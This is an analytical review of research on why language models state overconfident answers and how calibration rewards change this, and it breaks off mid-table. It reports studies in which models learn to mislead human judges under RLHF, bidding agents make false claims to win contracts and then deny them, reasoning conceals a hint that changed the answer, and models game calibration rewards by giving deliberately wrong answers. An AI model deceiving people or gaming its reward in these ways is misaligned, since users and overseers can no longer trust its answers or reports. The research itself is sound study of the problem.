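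*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: one that was only pretrained, one that also learned to imitate example answers, and one that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The DPO version was the worst calibrated of the three. The paper's explanation is that learning to predict text favours good calibration, while preference training does not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods it compares.

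Pretrained models can help correct the confidence of finished ones. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), researchers used a smaller pretrained model to adjust the confidence of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and reduced its calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

However, training after pretraining does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that finished Qwen3 models of several sizes were better calibrated than their pretrained versions on all three confidence measures it used. The result may depend on the training data and on how researchers measure confidence.

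Newer models still rarely signal that they may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (May 2026), Sadi, Tasin and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question twice, once in full and once without a key detail, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions.

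The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged more often in wrong answers than in correct ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but hedging was a poor guide to whether an answer was wrong. Someone using the wording to tell wrong answers from correct ones would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Most were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely", which fits the preference that Zhou and colleagues found in raters. But Sadi and colleagues also told the models to be concise, which may have discouraged hedging, and they did not compare the models with their pretrained versions.

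### More convincing without being more correct

A model can also sound sure by arguing well for a wrong answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They had people judge work that the models produced before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

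For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots and the other on people's judgements of this task. For programs, they imitated a hurried human tester by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Training | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong work that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
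| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more correct. The question-answering model made up more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so judges had to rely on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' work as on the untrained models' work, so their mistakes weren't simply due to less effort.

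Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and Wen and colleagues didn't measure how confident the models were. But the experiment shows that training can increase people's trust in wrong answers even when nobody intends it to.

### Winning a customer

When companies use language models as agents that act on their own, a customer's decision can take the place of a rater's. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 made-up scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both of the client's terms, so both have a reason to lie.

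A language model, GPT-4o, played the client and saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o also acted as an auditor, comparing each claim with the bidder's true abilities. After a session, the agent learned whether it had won, reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own strategy. These are the results when its instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Agent | Contracts won, before → after | Sessions with a false claim, before → after | Turns with a false claim, before → after |
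|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |

The agents were already making false claims in most sessions before they revised anything, so they didn't learn to lie from the competition. After revising, they lied in more of their turns and won much more often. Some of the extra wins may have come from better salesmanship.

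The low starting figures are also odd. They match a test in which each bidder submitted one proposal and the two bidders together won at most 12% of the contracts. The client must usually have chosen neither, although it was told to pick a winner. Ying and colleagues don't explain this, and it makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret.

In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three agents, the researchers encouraged some agents to be honest when they revised their strategies. These agents could also win, and Gemini won every contract. But about 40% of their turns still contained false claims, so their success is weak evidence of how well a fully honest bidder would do. Strategies that encouraged deception worked more reliably in new scenarios. Qwen won every contract with such a strategy, but only 67% with an honesty-guided one.

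Ying and colleagues then asked the agents to identify their own deceptive statements. Agents that had revised their strategies freely, or with encouragement to be honest, admitted all the deception the auditor had found. Among agents encouraged to deceive, Gemini admitted 67% of the deception and Qwen 70%. Some agents admitted deceiving the client but defended it as necessary or as part of their instructions. The denials don't show that the agents believed their own claims, though Ying and colleagues call them self-deception. An agent told to win at all costs may also lie when asked whether it deceived the client.

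The agents revised their strategies only once, and the revisions changed their written instructions, not the models' internal settings. The experiment therefore can't show what many rounds of selection would produce, or whether reward training would have the same effect. Another weakness is that one language model served as both client and auditor, though two human experts checked 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time. The client also never saw the finished work, so a bidder that promised a website in 14 days faced no penalty for taking 21, and past customers couldn't warn new ones.

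### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate public policy. After each of their three speeches, the models stated their chance of winning. Only one side wins each debate, so the estimates of well-calibrated debaters should average 50% over many debates. Both debaters could still sometimes expect to win the same debate, because each might notice different things.

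| Debate | Average after first speech | Average after last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model, told that their opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, with estimates visible to the opponent | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Copies of one model, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished by putting their own chance of winning above 75%. The models gave each estimate after writing their own speech but before seeing their opponent's speech from the same round. This timing may have made their own side look stronger, although a well-calibrated debater would have allowed for the speech it hadn't seen. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to consider how they might lose as well as how they might win, their confidence rose by only about 3 points during the debate.

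Prasad and Nguyen mention Johnson and Fowler's contest model as a possible explanation, but the language models' first estimates were about the same whether or not the opponent could see them. So there is no sign that the models were trying to intimidate each other. Human feedback could also be the cause, and so could human writing, since college debaters also put their chances of winning at about 65% on average. Testing pretrained models might have helped to tell these two causes apart, but Prasad and Nguyen didn't do so. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

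Confidence may also help a model persuade another model. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to change its answer when the other was more confident. Models that kept their answer did not become less confident. However, the researchers had told both models to be confident, and couldn't tell whether the stated confidence was persuasive or the more confident arguments were better.

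### When people can check the answers

Sounding sure should bring less reward when the rater can find out whether an answer is right. Wen and colleagues tested this by training models on actual correctness instead of human approval or a simplified test. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The check has to be thorough, though, because a weak one can reward a worse program that looks better. The programming model's reward depended on only the two simplest tests. In one example, its faulty program passed every test that the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

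People who learn the truth only after relying on an answer may also be slow to adjust. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people played 50 rounds of the trivia game and got feedback after each one. When the program's confidence matched its accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the remaining rounds, the program's confidence matched its accuracy again, but this group made the right choice only 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five needlessly doubtful answers recovered to 98%.

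Right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when raters check answers thoroughly. A rater who looks up a date and cares only about correctness will give "It was 1912" and "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1912" the same score, so the model no longer gains by hiding its doubt but doesn't gain by showing it either. To reward accurate expressions of doubt, the scoring has to depend on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer.

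## What happens when the reward pays for accurate confidence

If language models are overconfident because training rewards them for it, changing the reward should make them less overconfident. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by making the reward depend on both a model's answer and its stated confidence.

### A reward that makes the true chance the best one to state

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

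correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared part is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions such as "a 70% chance of rain".

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and loses 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 100%, it earns 1 when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong, for an average of only 0.20. In general, an answer with a chance p of being right earns on average

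p² − (q − p)²

The second part is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the same answer would earn 0.6 on average whatever confidence the model stated.

A model scores zero if it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, even though that confidence is perfectly accurate. A calibrated model scores p² on average, where p is the chance that its answer is right. That is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model still scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

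Some other proper scoring rules lack this safeguard. The logarithmic rule adds ln(q) to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence earns about −0.07 on average, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and earn 0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that if the penalty has an upper limit, a large enough reward for being right always makes the answer most likely to be right the best choice.

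### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 15,000 mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested each copy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

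| | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: starting model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| Mathematics: starting model | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
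| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with little or no loss of accuracy. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a university news article, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%. That matches the result on HotpotQA, but on unfamiliar tasks the error fell by only about half compared with ordinary reward training.

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer. Its accuracy and calibration error on HotpotQA add up to 100%, as they would if its confidence were always 100%. Constant high confidence can look like good calibration on an easy test. Every version of the model got about 90% of one set of common-sense questions right, so high confidence on every question was close to its accuracy.

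But the starting model was already badly overconfident, so right-or-wrong rewards can't have been the original cause. They didn't reward high stated confidence either, because the researchers asked the model for its confidence only after training. They did nothing to correct the existing overconfidence. The RLCR result therefore shows that a reward can remove overconfidence, which is weaker evidence for the selection explanation than showing that a reward produced it.

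RLCR also includes instructions to analyse uncertainty before stating a confidence, and these might have improved calibration by themselves. When the researchers gave those instructions to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 9, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

RLCR helped some models more than others. On the same task, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 9 after RLCR, compared with 38 after ordinary reward training, while the newer Qwen3-8B had errors of 23 and 36. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR models could also assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

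*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed test. It compares a series of rewards that all make it best for a model to state its true chance of being correct, but that differ in whether overstating that chance loses more than understating it. If stated confidence follows the reward, models should become less overconfident as the relative penalty for overstating grows. Three small models mostly did, and the ones rewarded only for correctness were generally the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, where it often failed to follow the required answer format. These results support the selection explanation better than a single comparison does, because they link the size of the bias to how heavily the reward penalizes overstating relative to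 understating.

### Betting on an answer

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic rule to train only the model's stated confidence. The model first answers a question, and the training then treats that answer as fixed. This avoids the rule's main danger, which is that a model could earn points by answering badly on purpose.

The researchers describe the task as a betting game in which high confidence is a large bet. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is −0.67 for stating 60% confidence and −0.98 for stating 90%. When calculating the reward, the researchers limit how close the confidence can get to 0% or 100%, because a confident mistake could otherwise bring an infinite loss.

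On trivia questions, the method reduced Llama-3-8B's calibration error from 35 points to 2, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Before this training, the model had mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10, but afterward it used much more of the scale. On medical exam questions that it had not trained on, the error fell from 45 to 11, but on common-sense questions it stayed at about 29.

Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high stated confidence, and developed two methods to correct that bias during human-feedback training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested both methods on the trivia questions and found calibration errors of 33 and 36 points, about the same as with no training. Removing the reward for sounding sure may not be enough if the model was already overconfident, although Bani-Harouni and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own.

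### Giving up on hard questions

Rewarding calibration can reduce accuracy when the reward also shapes the model's answers. Damani and colleagues trained one model on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correct answers. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

Even when a reward includes correctness, a model can sometimes earn more by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence than by making a real attempt. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards that combine correctness and confidence, including RLCR's reward with the squared penalty doubled. Under that reward, a calibrated model with probability p of being right earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so it scores better on those questions. With the logarithmic rule,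 this happens when p is below about 65%.

The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus the logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. It sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a user might prefer to an answer that would probably be wrong. The doubled penalty works like a reward for abstaining when the chance of answering correctly is below 50%. But on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, even on easy problems that the model could otherwise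 solve 53% of the time.

A model does not always learn to give up when the reward favours doing so. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty had almost no effect on accuracy, even for problems the model solved only about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues also found that the logarithmic rule ruined a model's performance on an artificial guessing task but reduced accuracy on HotpotQA only from 62.1% to 59.5%.

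The doubled penalty is bounded, but that is not enough to make it safe. Tan and colleagues prove that a proper scoring rule must reward a right answer given with almost no confidence at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Under RLCR, both get 0. With the doubled penalty, the right answer gets −1 and the wrong one 0, so a model that expects to be wrong has a reason to give an answer that is sure to be wrong. A rule that meets this condition is safe even if its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited.

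### Models that never try low confidence

Changing the reward can also fail because the model rarely produces the behaviour being rewarded. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three open models before reward training. All three stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and they often stated high confidence in wrong answers.

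Reward training can't reinforce a statement that the model never makes. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 tries and 40% in the other. Stating 40% earns more reward, but the model does it so rarely that the average update towards it is about 25 times smaller than if the model stated the two figures equally often. Natural selection is similarly slow when a useful variant is very rare.

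Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that its calibration error fell during training, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model mainly shifted between a few confidence values that it used often. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from one mathematics benchmark to a much harder one, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

Their remedy is to teach the model a wider range of confidence before reward training begins. They have it answer each question 50 times, then assign each answer a confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right answer gets 65% and a wrong one 15%. The model then trains on a set of examples with equal numbers at each confidence level. It learns to imitate the confidence figures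 in all of them, but the reasoning only in the correct answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.5 | 51.5 |
| RLCR | 14.5 | 31.2 |
| Wider range of confidence first, then RLCR | 8.6 | 18.2 |

The extra stage also improved calibration with four other training methods, including the betting reward, and slightly raised average accuracy. So a model that stays overconfident under a new reward may have had too little variation to learn from. The result for RLCR alone doesn't show that its reward was too weak.

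### Learning when not to answer

A stated confidence helps only if someone acts on it. Developers can also train a model to abstain by giving "I don't know" a fraction c of full credit, so that answering has a higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above c.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that ordinary reward training works badly here. With c at 0.4, a small Qwen3 model eventually abstained on every training question. A model that solves few problems at first earns more reward by abstaining than by trying, so it tries less. Once it has almost stopped trying, it no longer produces the correct answers that would teach it to try again.

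They therefore changed what the training maximises for each question to

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(chance of avoiding an error)

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. So a model that has nearly given up still has a strong incentive to try.

Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time at the boldest setting and 8.9% at the most cautious. The success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model had replaced most of its errors with abstentions. It also had more successes and fewer errors than an RLCR model that abstained whenever its stated confidence was below a threshold.

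The new formula doesn't eliminate guessing. If c is 0.8 and the model solves a question on 30% of its attempts, the plain reward is highest when the model never answers, but the new formula's reward is highest when it answers about 29% of the time. The AIME figures imply that at most two thirds of the answers the model still gave in the cautious setting were right.

The same approach worked in Minesweeper, where the safe alternative is to avoid the mines without finishing the board. With no reward for playing safe, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. It hit mines increasingly often towards the end, when a gamble was its last chance of any reward. With c at 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer moves kept more boards winnable, but they didn't test this.

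*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model trained to follow whatever accuracy target the user states, with the same penalties that Kalai and colleagues had written into their prompts. In an earlier attempt by another group, the model ignored the target. He, He and colleagues attribute this largely to a routine training step that compares several replies to the same question and divides their rewards by how much those rewards vary. Suppose half the replies are wrong and half are abstentions. Whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, this step turns the rewards into −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions, so a severe penalty has the same effect on training as a mild one.

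After the researchers removed the division and gradually reduced the most extreme rewards during training, Qwen3-4B did become more cautious at higher targets. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. It was still not cautious enough for the 90% target.

### From small models to deployed ones

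Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but two used larger ones. He and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, also trained a model with 30 billion parameters, and it was overconfident less often than one trained with RLCR.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) used models of 7 and 30 billion parameters based on designs from their company, Cohere. The models state one confidence before reasoning about a question and another after answering it. The reward compares the earlier confidence with the share of attempts that succeed, and the later one with whether that answer is right. On mathematics problems, this roughly halved the smaller model's calibration error compared with the best method that uses only one confidence estimate. It also gave the larger model the lowest calibration error of the methods tested.

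So the effect persists at 30 billion parameters, but leading commercial models are probably much larger and go through many more kinds of training. Faulty rewards may also do more damage in those models, since Damani and colleagues expect larger models to be more likely to give wrong answers on purpose to improve calibration.

The studies by ByteDance and Cohere researchers don't show that either company trains its products this way. OpenAI says it now trains its models to recognise when they can't answer reliably and to say so, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, but the article doesn't specify the reward. Google's Gemini 4 models are cautious, but their benchmark scores can't show which kind of training made them so.

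These rewards also need a way to check whether an answer is right, and many chatbot requests don't come with one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another language model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, could judge the answers instead. The trained model's stated confidence would then match how often the judge marks its answers right, so it would still be too high wherever the judge marks convincing mistakes as correct.

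## Whether an overconfident model holds a false belief

Suppose a language model states 90% confidence in answers that are right only half the time. Its reports are overconfident, and developers can make them more or less so by changing the reward. By McKay and Dennett's criteria, this overconfidence is an adaptive misbelief only if the error brings a systematic benefit, it is a real belief rather than a rule for what to do, and the benefit comes from the belief itself.

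### Does training count as selection?

The benefit is systematic in at least one sense, because under right-or-wrong scoring a guess has a better expected score than "I don't know" on every question. The gain doesn't depend on a lucky accident like a missed flight. It is less clear that training is a form of selection. Natural selection works on populations of organisms that reproduce, while training usually adjusts the parameters of a single model.

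Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. Arthur's example, adapted from Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Neander, is a lock with 23 letter wheels that opens on a single phrase. Trying one random combination per second, it would take about 10²⁵ years to open. If each wheel stayed in place once it showed the right letter, it would take about ten minutes. There is only one lock, and nobody copies it. Arthur calls this process cumulative selection and says that it occurs whenever a system varies at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before.

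A network in training easily meets the last two conditions. Its settings change in small steps, and the steps shrink as its errors do, so good settings last longer than bad ones. The condition of random variation is harder to meet, because the training algorithm calculates which changes would reduce the error and makes those. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a kind of artificial selection but calls this calculation the crucial difference from evolution, where mutations are random. Arthur replies that including biased variation does little harm, and compares training to selective breeding. The comparison isn't exact, since a breeder chooses which animals reproduce but not which mutations they have.

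Reward training fits Arthur's definition better than pretraining does, because the model writes its answers partly at random. A confident guess and an "I don't know" are both variants in this sense.

Whether the resulting habit has a proper function depends on which account of functions one accepts. For Garson, a trait's function is whatever effect made it spread or outlast its rivals in a population whose members affect one another's chances of doing so. A model's possible answers to a question meet that last condition because their probabilities add up to 100%, so if guessing becomes more likely, abstaining becomes less likely. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) instead places the competition inside the network. A large network starts with many random patterns in its settings, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest.

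Garson's critics reply that rocks in a tumbler also affect how long the other rocks last, yet nobody thinks their hardness has a function. Garson accepts that one version of this objection requires him to revise the theory substantially. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, argues that functions that things acquire merely by lasting longer are at best a marginal case, because they explain less than functions acquired through reproduction.

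Millikan's theory requires copying. Roloff explains that, for Millikan, one thing copies another if a difference in the original would have produced a matching difference in the copy. A photocopied page qualifies, but a child's left arm doesn't, because parents who had each lost an arm would still have a child with two. By this standard, each version of a network might count as a copy of the previous one, since most differences in the earlier settings would carry over. But Millikan also requires that things with the trait did better than things without it, and ordinary training keeps only one version at a time. Developers do make that kind of comparison when they test several models and build on the best.

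On Millikan's theory, a trait can also get its function indirectly. A synapse, a connection between brain cells, doesn't reproduce, but the philosopher Brandon Conley points out that it can get its function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism evolved to produce such connections. Developers copy training algorithms from one project to the next because the algorithms produce models that score well. If the function of these algorithms is to produce high-scoring models, a confident manner that they produce could inherit the function of earning a high score. Garson's account would give it much the same function.

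### Separating confidence from what comes with it

Fodor objected that history can't separate a function from a by-product that always accompanied it. Training raises the same difficulty. Suppose raters prefer short answers. Hedges make answers longer, so a model that learns from these raters will hedge less, and confidence and reward will rise together in the training records. The confidence would be a by-product of brevity, much as the heart's sound is a by-product of pumping.

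According to Roloff, Millikan's theory deals with this by requiring that differences in the trait caused differences in success, and for a general reason rather than through a string of coincidences. It isn't enough that the trait became more common along with some effect. Fodor objects that the record of what happened may not be enough to identify which differences in the trait caused the differences in success.

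Developers can repeat a model's training with one pressure removed, which biologists can't do with human evolution. They could retrain the same pretrained model with the reward corrected for length and everything else unchanged. If the model still stopped hedging, brevity couldn't be the whole explanation. The RLCR experiments similarly trained copies of one model on the same problems with different rewards, and the copies ended up stating very different levels of confidence.

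The distinction matters for truth as well as confidence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that pretraining adjusts a model according to how probable the next word was, so it doesn't correct a sentence that is false but probable. Later training can penalize an answer for being false, but when people supply the scores, it does so only if they think the answer is false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues on similar grounds that this later training directs a model's internal representations towards human beliefs.

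Chance affects every training run, so repeating the training once isn't enough, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. However many times the training is repeated, a network with accurate internal confidence and exaggerated reports gets the same reward as one whose internal confidence is exaggerated too, because the reward depends only on what the model writes. Training with a different reward can therefore show why the reports are inflated, but researchers have to look inside the model or watch what it does to find out whether its internal confidence is inflated too.

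### Internal and stated confidence

There is evidence that models contain more information about their own accuracy than their wording shows. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. GPT-5-mini mostly declined SimpleQA questions that it would have got wrong, but it answered nearly all of them when instructed in a note to guess. The note changed the model's policy for when to answer. It contained no information about what the model knew, so a false belief about its own knowledge can't explain the change. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues discuss the related possibility that a model's claims can diverge from its internal beliefs.

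Researchers look for such gaps with probes, small programs that learn to read some fact from a network's internal activity. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to study how models explain their answers. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "An expert indicates the answer is A". The models often switched to the suggested answer and then wrote reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

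The researchers set aside the responses that mentioned the hint. On the rest, they tested how well their probes could tell answers that the hint had changed from answers that would have been the same anyway. For comparison, they gave the same task to another language model, GPT-5-nano, which read the full written reasoning. A probe applied to the internal activity before any reasoning appeared did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and one applied after the reasoning did better. For two of the three models, a probe could also identify the answer the hint had suggested more than 86% of the time, even when the model hadn't followed the hint.

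So a model's written account can leave out something that shaped its answer and is still present in its internal activity. The experiment didn't measure confidence, but its result makes it plausible that a model that states 90% confidence could also be leaving out internal signs of doubt.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model holds a belief, though. A doctor can detect diabetes in a photograph of a patient's retina, but the patient may not know they are ill. Likewise, a probe might detect a wrong answer from information the network never uses. To show that internal doubt works like a belief, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model's answers and choices changed too.

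### How well models predict their own success

Other evidence suggests that models really do misjudge what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable models were generally no better calibrated, but in Anthropic's Claude family the more capable models were less overconfident.

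The researchers then attached stakes to the estimates by offering each model nine contracts in a row, with $1 for solving a task and a $1 penalty for failing. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

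Barkan and colleagues found that each model behaved roughly as a rational decision-maker would if its stated probabilities were correct, but made worse decisions than it could have because those probabilities were too high. The experimenters had both the models' choices and a separate estimate of the odds, the kind of evidence that was missing for men in singles bars and animals fleeing from sticks. If the stated figure were only a manner of speaking, the model would have no reason to act on it.

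A model's choices and its stated confidence don't always change together. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, while its stated chance of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. It could also mean that the model's choices reflected its failures but its stated confidence didn't. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations, because the researchers inferred each model's attitude to risk from the same choices. GPT-4.1 changed neither its estimates nor its choices, and it made almost no profit.

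Longer tasks produce larger errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that typically required changing several files. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either while watching the work or after seeing the finished code.

| | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | Finished code |
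|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for attempts that failed, so the drop doesn't show that the models were recognizing their failures. The estimates for finished code were hardly more informative. Given one successful attempt and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex rated the success higher about 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. These estimates don't look like accurate beliefs with a fixed exaggeration added, because a model that judged its work accurately and then added 40 points to every estimate would still have ranked the attempts well.

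The estimates were too high in every pairing, including when a model rated another model's code, so favoring their own work doesn't fully explain the models' overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other code, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copies of the model to look for bugs. One reviewer had given a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. With the new instructions, it traced the code further, found that another function would still leave out the missing information, and lowered its estimate to 25%, and the fix did fail. The reviewer's first estimate was false because it hadn't looked hard enough and so had poor evidence, and it doesn't seem to have been hiding a doubt.

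The averages are more mixed. The instructions lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by almost the same amount for working code (11 points) as for faulty code (12 points). We would expect this if the instructions had made the model report more cautiously without improving its judgement. Claude's and Gemini's estimates fell further for faulty code than for working code, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

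Newer models make the same error. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. Moore and Healy would expect this of anyone who is unsure how hard a task is and adjusts only partway. The incomplete adjustment could therefore be a tolerated limit, although that wouldn't explain why the estimates start so high.

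### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Varying the penalty in Barkan and colleagues' contracts would help show whether an overconfident model holds a false belief. Suppose a model states an 80% chance of success on tasks that it solves half the time, and success always pays $1.

| Penalty for failure | Accept if the chance is above | Average profit if the chance were 80% | Average profit at the true 50% |
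|---|---|---|---|
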